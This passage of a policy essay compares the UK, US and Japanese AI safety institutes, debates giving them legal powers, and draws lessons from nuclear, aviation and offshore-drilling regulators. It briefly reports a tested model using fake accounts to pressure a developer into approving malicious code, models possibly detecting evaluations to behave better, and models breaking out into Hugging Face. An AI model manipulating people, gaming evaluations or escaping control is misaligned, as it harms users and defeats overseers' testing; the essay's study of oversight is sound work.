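Defenders of the Japanese approach could answer that the UK institute has no power to demand models either. It presumably got access to Mythos because Anthropic thought its testers would be useful, so Japan may need better testers more than it needs a new law. Japanese testers could also check for safeguards that work in English but may fail in Japanese, which British testers can't easily do. Japan's institute has already taken part in international exercises on testing models in different languages, and it can run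 such tests without the developer's permission once a model is on sale.

That answer is fair for released models, and the hiring plan follows from it. For unreleased models, it depends on recruitment that had hardly begun by March 2026 and on developers continuing to see some benefit in cooperating. The institute's foreign counterparts can help somewhat, but they may have promised a developer to keep the most useful details confidential.

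The institute's two aims could also become harder to reconcile if Japan's industrial policy succeeds. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) includes plans to develop trustworthy foundation models and to secure "AI Sovereignty", meaning less dependence on other countries for important AI systems. Suppose a Japanese company trained a frontier model with public support, and shortly before its launch abroad the institute found that the model could help people attack power stations. The institute would have easier access to the company than it has to Anthropic. But it would have to report a danger in a nationally supported project to a group of ministries that includes METI, and under the present law the government could only advise the company to delay the launch.

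## What would legal powers add to an institute's work, and what would they cost?

None of the three institutes can make a developer hand over a model or hold back a release. Supporters of new powers argue that under voluntary testing, developers can refuse, delay or narrow access, testers who depend on a company's goodwill may be too lenient, and a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act. Many opponents accept at least part of this argument, but they worry that legal powers would damage the research that makes an institute valuable, and that a country without large AI developers of its own could achieve little with them.

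### The argument for powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made an early case for legal powers in *Safety first?* (2024), when the UK institute was six months old. For the paper, researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations and learned that even cooperative developers usually let testers only send prompts to a model and read its answers, not examine its training data. Testers might confirm that a model could explain how to make a certain toxin, but they would struggle to rule out abilities that nobody had thought to test.

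The researchers also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer alters a model after the institute has tested it. The results may then describe a version that few customers ever use, and even small changes can undo a model's safeguards. A legal right of access could fix this if it covered the final version of the model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted approval powers as well as access. It compared voluntary testing to a system in which drug companies set their own standards and no regulator can refuse approval, and concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". That goes too far, because the UK institute's red team has got companies to repair safeguards without such powers, and a minister who knows about a dangerous model can at least warn hospitals.

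The essay's case for a power to block releases is also in tension with its argument that current evaluations cannot show whether an AI product is safe, partly because a model, unlike a drug, has no fixed use. If that argument is right, officials would often have to decide on poor evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute answers that the power has to come first. Drug regulators can insist on good trials because companies cannot sell without approval, whereas an AI developer has little reason to pay for a demanding test that nobody requires. This plausibly explains how tests improve, but officials would still have to make decisions in the meantime. They could reasonably start with dangers they can already measure fairly well, such as hacking.

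Supporters of legal powers disagree about who should hold them. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted both the UK institute and sector regulators to be able to compel access and block releases. By July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it instead wanted a dedicated regulator to compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harm came to light. It praised the UK institute's technical ability but thought the UK institute was too disconnected from anyone who could act on its findings. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning the UK institute itself into the regulator.

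Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar diagnosis in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, which lists ten gaps in British arrangements for AI safety. These include the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee was particularly concerned that when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company's view currently prevails.

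### How often developers have withheld access

The record since 2023 supports the complaint about access, although the reasons for withholding it have changed.

The first dispute began within months of the Bletchley summit. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give the UK institute their latest models before release, but by May 2024 three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access the UK institute requested. Politico had reported that spring that only Google DeepMind had cooperated, and had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies that had not. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea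 that was very difficult to implement. Nobody had published the exact terms of the commitment, so it is hard to tell whether any company broke it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind model, in March 2025. TIME later confirmed that the company had not given the UK institute the model beforehand. Google usually reports safety tests in a model card, but it published this one 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter of protest. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) described the letter as accusing the company of violating its safety commitments.

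Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments and that the UK institute was among the outside bodies that had tested Gemini 2.5. It did not say that the testing came before the release. In April, Google's head of product for Gemini had given a different explanation for the missing model card. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, he said the company considered the model an "experimental" release, although anyone could use it free of charge. If developers decide what counts as a "release", a promise to test models before release does little to ensure that testing happens before the public can use them.

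In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to the UK institute. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible". Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. That is true only if the reports from 2024 were wrong. The institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week.

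The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report of 24 September that Stan (2026) relays in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the models at issue were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days before the Politico report. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

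The White House soon relented. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

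Voluntary access has also worked many times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute was already getting early access to recent frontier models from developers including Google DeepMind. Nobody has published a full list of the models that the institute asked for and did not get, so the known failures may be most of the total or only the ones that reached a journalist.

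A British law requiring access would have helped in some of these cases more than others. It would easily have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Parliament could define a release as any public availability. It would probably have overcome Meta's reluctance in 2024 too, because filling in another country's forms is inconvenient but not reason enough to leave its market. In September 2026, however, the law would have put two American companies under a legal duty that conflicted with a request from the White House, and presumably at least one of them would have followed the request.

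### Whether dependence softens the findings

It is harder to check whether dependence on companies makes testers more lenient, because outsiders cannot see what testers choose to leave out. Ritchie observes that companies get a useful free service from the UK institute, and that even its evaluation of Mythos emphasised the model's increased capabilities as much as its risks. An official report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking also makes it more attractive to some customers.

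An episode from October 2026 suggests that the institute can still contradict a company it relies on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they had detected that they were being evaluated. If they had detected the evaluation, some of the improvement might disappear outside testing. The institute made this disagreement public about two weeks after regaining access to American models.

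Ritchie is more worried about the future. If the institute warns a company about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyers could use the warning to show negligence. As models become more dangerous, a cautious legal department might therefore prefer not to have them tested. Voluntary access could then work well for years but fail once a model is dangerous enough to really need testing.

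### The argument for a body without powers

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) is the best-known argument for keeping regulatory powers out of the UK institute. The think tank wrote it with people from industry, universities and civil society while Labour was still planning an AI bill. The paper recommended making the UK institute an independent technical body with a statutory basis, free of day-to-day political control, but said it "should not become a regulator" because this would threaten its status as a trusted adviser.

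The Tony Blair Institute still supported regulating AI. It wanted the law to require large developers to keep the safety commitments they had already made, and thought the country might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. Its model for the UK institute was the National Data Guardian, an official who advises the health service on the use of patients' data. The Guardian is legally independent of the health department but cannot punish a hospital that mishandles records. That power belongs to the Information Commissioner's Office.

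The 2024 paper's premise that existing models posed only limited risks to cyber security and national security has been out of date since Anthropic announced Mythos. The paper concluded that these risks did not yet justify a restrictive approach. But its argument about trust doesn't depend on that premise, and is still the main objection to giving an institute legal powers.

One objection to legal powers is that they would discourage developers from consulting the institute informally. An engineer who notices odd behaviour during a training run can now call someone at the institute and ask whether they have seen it before. If the institute could fine the company, a lawyer would want to review the question first and might prefer that the engineer not ask it. Officials can use legal powers to obtain documents they know to ask for, but these powers are much less effective at getting engineers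 to volunteer their concerns.

To address this, Ritchie proposes keeping the tester and the regulator apart, with strict limits on the information that passes between them. He notes that companies already trust the safety institute not to pass confidential material to existing regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees communications. The Tony Blair Institute instead wanted the safety institute to have a mandate to share relevant information with sector regulators, partly so that they could hold developers to their commitments. Regulators would learn more this way, but companies would have nearly as much reason to be guarded as if the tester could fine them directly. Under Ritchie's proposal, companies may speak more freely, but the tester could not alert the regulator to what they said.

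A reasonable compromise would be to make disclosure depend on severity. An institute could keep ordinary faults confidential while the developer repaired them, but would have to report a danger to life. Developers would know the rule in advance, and most of what they told the institute could be kept confidential.

### Slower research and harder recruitment

A body with the legal power to stop a company from selling its product has to give notice, hear the company's side, explain its decision and defend it on appeal. Frontier developers release models quickly. In about three weeks of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Mythos 5.1, Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An approval system that took a month per model would have had a backlog by mid-September.

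But most of this procedure comes with the power to forbid or punish, which testing does not require. Parliament could also prevent officials' delays from holding up a model, for example by letting a company release it after 30 days unless the regulator had objected. The Tony Blair Institute favoured leaving technical details such as thresholds and the form of access out of the main statute, so that expert bodies could update them. That would help the rules keep up with the models, but Parliament would have less control over the rules.

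Giving an institute legal powers would cost a considerable amount of money. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the running cost of established safety regulators at more than £100 million a year, and thought regulating AI might cost more because of the specialists and computing power involved. It suggested fees or levies on industry, which drug companies and banks already pay. The Tony Blair Institute also saw a strong case for industry contributions to safety testing. A minister who dislikes the regulator's findings cannot easily cut an approval fee, but the fee means that developers pay the body that regulates them.

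The evidence on recruitment is weaker than either side admits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with bringing leading technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies. Its staff came to do research, and some would probably leave if they had to spend their time writing compliance notices. Others might like a job in which companies had to act on their findings. No government has yet given an established institute new powers and shown how many of its researchers stayed. The problem would be smaller if lawyers and inspectors handled enforcement and the researchers kept doing research. If a separate regulator held the powers instead, it would compete with the institute for the same few specialists.

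### How much leverage an importing country has

Smith argues that Britain's dependence on foreign models makes regulation risky, since quick access to the best models matters for the economy and for defence against cyberattacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute was more confident and thought Britain could make access for testers a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, though it preferred that Britain coordinate with the US and the EU.

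Market size matters less when another government controls the supply. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the American export controls on Fable and Mythos began on 12 June 2026 and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Users in allied countries lost both models without warning, and the controls stayed in place until 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. A few days later, researchers told MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

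Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported in 2025 that ministers had repeatedly delayed Labour's testing bill because they feared a backlash from the new American administration. Britain's dependence on the US therefore helps to explain why the UK institute has no legal powers, and it would also make such powers hard to use.

National powers also work better against some harms than others. If a chatbot starts sexual conversations with children, a British ban protects British children whatever the Americans decide. A British ban does much less about a model that helps someone abroad to make a virus, because the virus "won't politely stop at the UK border", as Ritchie puts it. Ritchie still thinks a regulator would be useful in such cases, because a government that can refuse a model has something to offer in negotiations.

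None of this applies to the US. Most leading developers are within reach of American courts, and the export controls on Anthropic showed that the government can stop a release. The US institute lacks powers because Congress and the president have chosen not to grant them.

### What the release-delay study can show

Opponents of regulation often cite figures on how many models reached the UK and the EU late or not at all. The figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI that Figueiredo (2026) reported at the end of June in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The researchers examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each model's arrival in the EU and the UK with its arrival in the US, then used public sources to judge the most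 likely reason for any difference.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 7% | 11% |
| The same figure for Meta alone | About 15% | About 26% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of its time | None | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus |

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases, a total that must include some models twice, once for each market. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

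This regulation was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than those that handle only text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything. That is weak reassurance, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight-year period, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended.

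The study therefore gives little support to the claim that safety powers would delay models in Britain. Britain had no law requiring safety tests during those eight years, so the 7% cannot include delays caused by such a law. A company that holds back a product because it trained on people's private photographs has a different problem from one that has to lend a model to testers for three weeks.

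The method also has limits. Companies seldom publish their full reasons for a delay, and they find it easier to blame a regulator than to admit that a product wasn't ready. The researchers could not observe what would have happened without the rules, so their judgements about what caused a delay are informed classifications, not measured effects.

Delays were more common in the EU than in the UK, although the two have broadly similar data protection laws. The researchers think this was because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, the drawbacks of a new power would depend largely on how clearly officials explained it and how predictably they used it. Delays had become rarer over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. They suggested that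 American national security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation, and the events of June and September support this.

### Five powers that need not come together

A legislature can grant an institute some powers without others, though both sides tend to discuss them as a package. When Canada was designing its institute in 2024, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute treated compelled access and approval before sale as distinct options in *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* and thought that either would require new legislation and gradual introduction. At least five powers are worth considering separately.

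| Power | What it would add | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Training records, internal test results and incident logs | Companies become more guarded in informal conversations |
| Require access | Tests of the final version before release | Conflicts with a foreign government that forbids sharing |
| Publish | Findings that neither a company nor a minister can suppress | Careless detail could help attackers |
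| Block a release | Time to repair a dangerous model | Needs a legal standard of danger, a fair procedure and appeals |
| Fine | A reason to obey the other rules | Turns technical disagreements into legal disputes |

The powers to demand information and to publish have relatively few drawbacks. Neither requires officials to decide how much risk society should accept, and a wrong demand for documents does far less harm than a wrong ban. A legal right to publish also protects an institute from its own government, as the US institute's silence since June 2026 illustrates. Compulsory access has greater drawbacks, because an institute that must test every frontier model loses some freedom to choose its research.

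Even perfect test results cannot settle whether to block a model's release. If a model finds security flaws, for example, someone must still judge whether its benefits outweigh the danger of letting criminals have it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought such decisions must ultimately rest with a government that answers to Parliament. That is a good reason not to give a laboratory the power to block releases, even for people who think someone should have it.

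A power to demand evidence needs a penalty behind it, or a company can ignore the demand. The penalty can come from a body other than the tester, as it has in American transport safety for decades.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the US and many serious accidents on railways, roads and water. Its investigators can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence or testify. If a company refuses, the board can ask a federal court to enforce the order. The board cannot write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine an airline for unsafe practices. In aviation, those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

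Most companies cooperate with the US National Transportation Safety Board without a subpoena. The board invites manufacturers and airlines to contribute their engineers to an investigation. This gives the board expertise it could not afford to employ, and the companies learn early what went wrong. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board turns to its legal powers when a company does not cooperate. In 2024, while the board was investigating a panel that had blown off a Boeing aircraft in flight, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission. The board cut off the company's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing.

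American law also deals with the fear that candour will be expensive, by barring anyone from using the board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This protection would address much of Ritchie's worry about negligence claims. It is narrower than the ban in H.R. 9363 on using a developer's information to regulate it, because the FAA can still change its rules in response to the board's findings.

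The board publishes its findings and recommendations. When it addresses a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for rejecting any part of it. Some recommendations lead to quick action. In March 2025, six weeks after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, the board urged the FAA to close a helicopter route when aircraft were using certain runways, and the FAA restricted the route within days. Other recommendations take decades. The board called for automatic train control after a collision in 1969, but Congress didn't require such a system on major lines until 2008, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

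After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an AI institute with the same powers could have demanded the logs, interviewed the engineers, published an account of how the models got out and recommended changes to every developer. The UK government's October amendment has a similar purpose but would give the powers to other officials. The board's record suggests that a body can compel evidence for decades and still have companies' engineers working beside its own. This is some evidence against the claim that any legal power destroys trust.

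The comparison is less helpful for pre-deployment testing. The board usually starts work after an accident, when there is wreckage to examine and the public wants answers, whereas an institute would have to demand access to a model that had not yet harmed anyone. Lawmakers would need to choose another trigger for testing, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a developer's finding that its model had passed a danger threshold.

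Aviation also has rules that help countries that import their aircraft. Under an international convention, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft can take part and must supply relevant information on request. When a Boeing 777 lost power and landed short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, British investigators led the inquiry, with help from the American board and Boeing. They could count on that help because of the treaty, not because of Britain's importance as a customer. For AI, the University of Surrey similarly recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. No such treaty exists for frontier models. In November 2026 the Commons committee began collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency.

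## Can a body that promotes an industry also watch over it?

Governments have often told one agency both to promote an industry and to keep it safe, then separated the two jobs after an accident or a loss of public trust. The US and Japanese AI institutes now have a mild version of this dual mandate. The histories of the older agencies give good reasons to be wary of it, but they are weaker evidence than the people who cite them often think.

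### The case for a promotional mandate

An institute that cannot compel developers needs something to offer them. If it helps a company deal with foreign governments and agree on test standards, the company has more reason to lend it an unreleased model. Consistent with this, three more developers signed testing agreements with the US institute after it took on promotional tasks. But OpenAI and Anthropic had signed before it did, and the UK institute has had early access to many models without having such tasks.

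A public body can also learn about an industry by working with it. When oil companies moved into deep water in the 1990s, neither they nor their American regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), knew how to operate there. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) describes how the MMS joined 16 oil and gas companies and 40 suppliers in a research project to develop the technology. Frontier AI is at a similar stage, and testers who don't work closely with developers may not know what to look for.

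One commercial argument is that customers such as banks can buy AI systems sooner if they trust an institute's tests. The Japanese government justifies much of its institute's guidance this way. Another argument is that if a country's test methods become the international standard, its companies avoid the cost of adapting to someone else's.

Caution can also do harm by slowing useful products. In *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, a submission to the White House for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, Nabil (2025) suggested that Congress consider giving regulators a statutory duty to support innovation when they apply AI rules. Regulators would then have to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risks of the product itself. Such a duty makes sense for a regulator deciding whether hospitals may use a diagnostic tool, but it matters much less for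 an institute that has no power to delay anything.

The best argument for a promotional mandate may be that it helps the body survive. The Trump administration gave the US institute promotional tasks instead of closing it, and might not have kept a body that did only safety work. Similarly, according to the Cato Institute's review of the book that grew out of Carrigan's dissertation, Congress almost abolished the MMS a little over a decade after its founding, and the agency's growing income from oil leases then helped to secure its future. Some of that income also paid for safety. The budget for offshore safety regulation fell by 24% after inflation in the 15 years to 1997. That year Congress let the MMS spend part of its rental income on its main offshore work, and over the next 12 years the safety budget grew by 28%.

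### Why safety work tends to lose

The main objection to combining the two roles is that an agency with several goals may neglect some of them, even if no one is corrupt. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) used economists' work on employers and employees to predict which goals will suffer. The prediction depends on whether work on one goal makes the others easier or harder to achieve, and on how well outsiders can measure success. Biber predicts that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of goals that are easy to measure.

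Suppose the director of an AI institute has to defend its budget. One team has persuaded 40 companies to adopt a test standard. Another has spent the year looking for signs that models deceive their testers and found none. Outsiders cannot tell whether there was no deception or the team missed it. The director therefore has a reason to move staff to the standards team, even if the director cares more about deception.

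Biber argues that this happens even when officials want exactly what the legislature wants. Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Carrigan cites a classic 1952 account by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who described American railways and their regulator defending each other's efforts to limit competition. Rules against gifts and taking jobs in the industry can reduce capture, but they would not help with the director's budget problem.

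Promoting an industry could affect how candid an institute is, as well as how much effort it puts into oversight. An official who has spent months assuring foreign governments that American models are trustworthy will find it awkward to announce that one of them isn't. Politicians make this harder, because they can celebrate a new factory or an export deal more easily than the prevention of an attack.

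But the theory does not predict that promotion always wins. Biber also stresses the professional interests of an agency's staff, and the origins of the MMS show why they matter. The US Geological Survey used to collect the government's oil and gas royalties, but it was an organisation of scientists and neglected this task in favour of research. The government created the MMS in 1982 largely to fix this. An AI institute full of safety researchers might likewise neglect its promotional tasks, at least until its leaders hired different people.

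### Two nuclear regulators

In 1954 Congress decided that the US urgently needed a private nuclear industry. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" and also to write rules to protect the public from radiation, according to the agency's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Atomic Energy Commission already ran the nuclear weapons programme.

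The Atomic Energy Commission tried to make reactors safe without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry", in the words of the NRC's *History*. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation limits, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. At public hearings in 1972, some of its own experts questioned its rules for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to prevent a meltdown.

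Congress abolished the commission without waiting for a disaster. By 1974, according to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. The supporters' view is unsurprising, since an industry that frightens people needs a regulator the public trusts. President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and the following January the NRC took over regulation and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

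The NRC (2014) wrote that the US "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" by separating regulator from promoter. The NRC was judging its own founding, and its early record was mixed. In 1979, four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated and found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Congress had changed the mandate, but many people from the old agency had moved to the NRC and kept their habits.

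In 2001, long after the American split, Japan set up its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the economy ministry, METI, which promoted nuclear power. NISA was supposed to be a safety regulator, while METI had the dual mandate of promotion and regulation.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its cooling, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Diet reported in July 2012 that NISA and the plant's operator had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all the plant's power. NISA had not made the operator prepare for one. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator.

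The promotional influence on NISA was sometimes direct. In July 2011 another power company, Chubu Electric, disclosed that NISA had asked it to arrange friendly questions at a 2007 public meeting about one of its plants. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The new law also restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that their careers would not depend on those ministries.

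### Aviation before and after 1996

Congress created the FAA in 1958 to regulate air commerce in a way that best promoted "its development and safety", and to promote civil aviation generally. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, and the transport secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to reconsider the agency's dual mandate, according to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*.

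Congress did so within five months, in a section of the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* called "Elimination of dual mandate". Despite the title, the FAA kept a duty to encourage the industry, but Congress made safety the highest priority. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress removed the words "its development and", and replaced "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" with "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology".

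Congress acted before the National Transportation Safety Board had finished its investigation. In August 1997 the board blamed a maintenance contractor for mishandling the oxygen generators that caught fire, and ValuJet for failing to supervise the contractor. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold, which the board had recommended after a fire in 1988. The FAA had decided that the benefit of the equipment didn't justify the cost. Its duty to promote airlines may have influenced that decision, but a regulator without that duty also has to weigh costs and can misjudge them.

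The new wording did not prevent a much larger failure, in which two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

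The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and the Republicans did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. Still, its findings suggest a cause that has little to do with the FAA's statutory purpose. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation and Boeing's influence over the oversight system among the report's five main factors. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, partly because it cannot hire enough people who understand the aircraft. An agency that depends on a company's engineers in this way is vulnerable to the company's influence, whether or not its mandate includes promoting the industry.

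### Offshore drilling

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, and regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that the government would break up the MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 separate agencies handled leasing, safety and revenue. The presidential commission on the spill agreed that the MMS had a built-in financial incentive to promote drilling, but it also blamed Congress and successive administrations for failing to support stricter oversight.

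The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) asked whether a different structure would have reduced the risk. Carrigan studied that question in detail and found that the tax collectors were largely not to blame. They worked mainly in Colorado, with their own managers and computer systems, far from the offshore inspectors in Louisiana. The two groups competed for money more than they worked together to raise it, and the offshore staff made the auditors' work harder by not passing on production data.

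Carrigan puts more of the blame on politics. In the agency's first 13 years, its officials testified at 21 congressional hearings that gave serious attention to offshore safety regulation. In the next 15 years they testified at one. Over the same period, Congress offered oil companies financial relief for drilling in deep water and ordered the agency to lease millions of acres that had been off limits. Opinion polls showed the public giving more priority to economic growth and less to environmental protection. President Obama said less than three weeks before the explosion that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills", and a month after it he condemned a "scandalously close relationship" between the agency and the oil companies.

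*Why Agencies Fail*, a blog essay on the spill, similarly concludes that the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up the permits for BP's well. If that is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure with the same shortage of inspectors.

This defence is more convincing for tax collection than for leasing. Carrigan accepts that the leasing and safety staff worked closely together and that their goals could conflict, and investigators found that some inspectors had taken gifts from the industry. Politicians also apply pressure through mandates. An official whose only statutory duty is safety can cite that duty when a senator demands faster permits, but an official who is also responsible for leasing lacks that excuse.

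The hearings also support Biber's theory. Congress could see when the MMS had failed to collect royalties, because auditors could add up the missing money. In years when a House committee questioned the agency about revenue, and in the years that followed, the revenue staff's budget did better than the offshore staff's by an average of $9.4 million a year. The safety staff had a good record until 2010, so nobody asked whether they had enough people.

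### Did the dual mandate cause the failures?

These four agencies are famous because they failed, so they cannot show how often a dual mandate leads to failure. Carrigan tried to find out using scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. He averaged the scores for how well programmes met their goals across 144 agencies, then compared agencies that only regulated, those that did not regulate, and those that combined regulation with other work.

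| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies did worst. After adjusting for budgets and political leanings, Carrigan put their disadvantage at 9.5 points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. It was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. (The Cato Institute's review says that mixed agencies scored 32% lower than pure regulators. On these figures they scored 24% lower; the pure regulators scored 32% higher.)

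This is evidence against combining jobs, but it does not fit the usual story that promotion drives out safety. The mixed agencies scored about equally poorly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and their other programmes (48.2). If the usual story were right, they should have done worse on regulation. Moreover, the other programmes included research, grants and tax collection, much of which promotes no industry.

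The scores are limited evidence because they measured whether programmes met their targets, not whether they prevented disasters. A Republican president's budget office also gave noticeably higher marks to agencies with a conservative reputation, though Carrigan adjusted for this. Only 11 of the agencies were purely regulatory. The comparison also cannot prove that mixed mandates affected the scores, since Congress may give such mandates to agencies whose work was already difficult.

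Carrigan narrows the warning in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, arguing that combined mandates usually do most harm when the additional goals conflict with the programme's own aims. This is close to Biber's view and fits the four cases fairly well. NISA is the clearest example of harm, because its parent ministry wanted reactors to keep running and every serious safety demand threatened to stop one. The case against the FAA's old mandate is the weakest, given what happened after Congress changed it. In all four cases, the dual mandate probably made it easier for industry and politicians to get their way, but they would have pushed in the same direction without it.

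Separating the two roles can also cause problems. Before the MMS existed, two agencies shared responsibility for managing offshore oil, and they coordinated so badly that the government could not stop companies from taking oil without reporting it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, which also sets interest rates. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, argued that the Fed's expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Congress let the Fed keep that role and created a vice chair for supervision to make it a higher priority.

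Another option Biber describes is for a second agency to monitor the first. The second agency may only be able to comment, or it may be able to block a decision, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can when another agency's project threatens an endangered species. The power to block protects the neglected goal better but leads to more delay and litigation.

### How far the comparison applies to AI institutes

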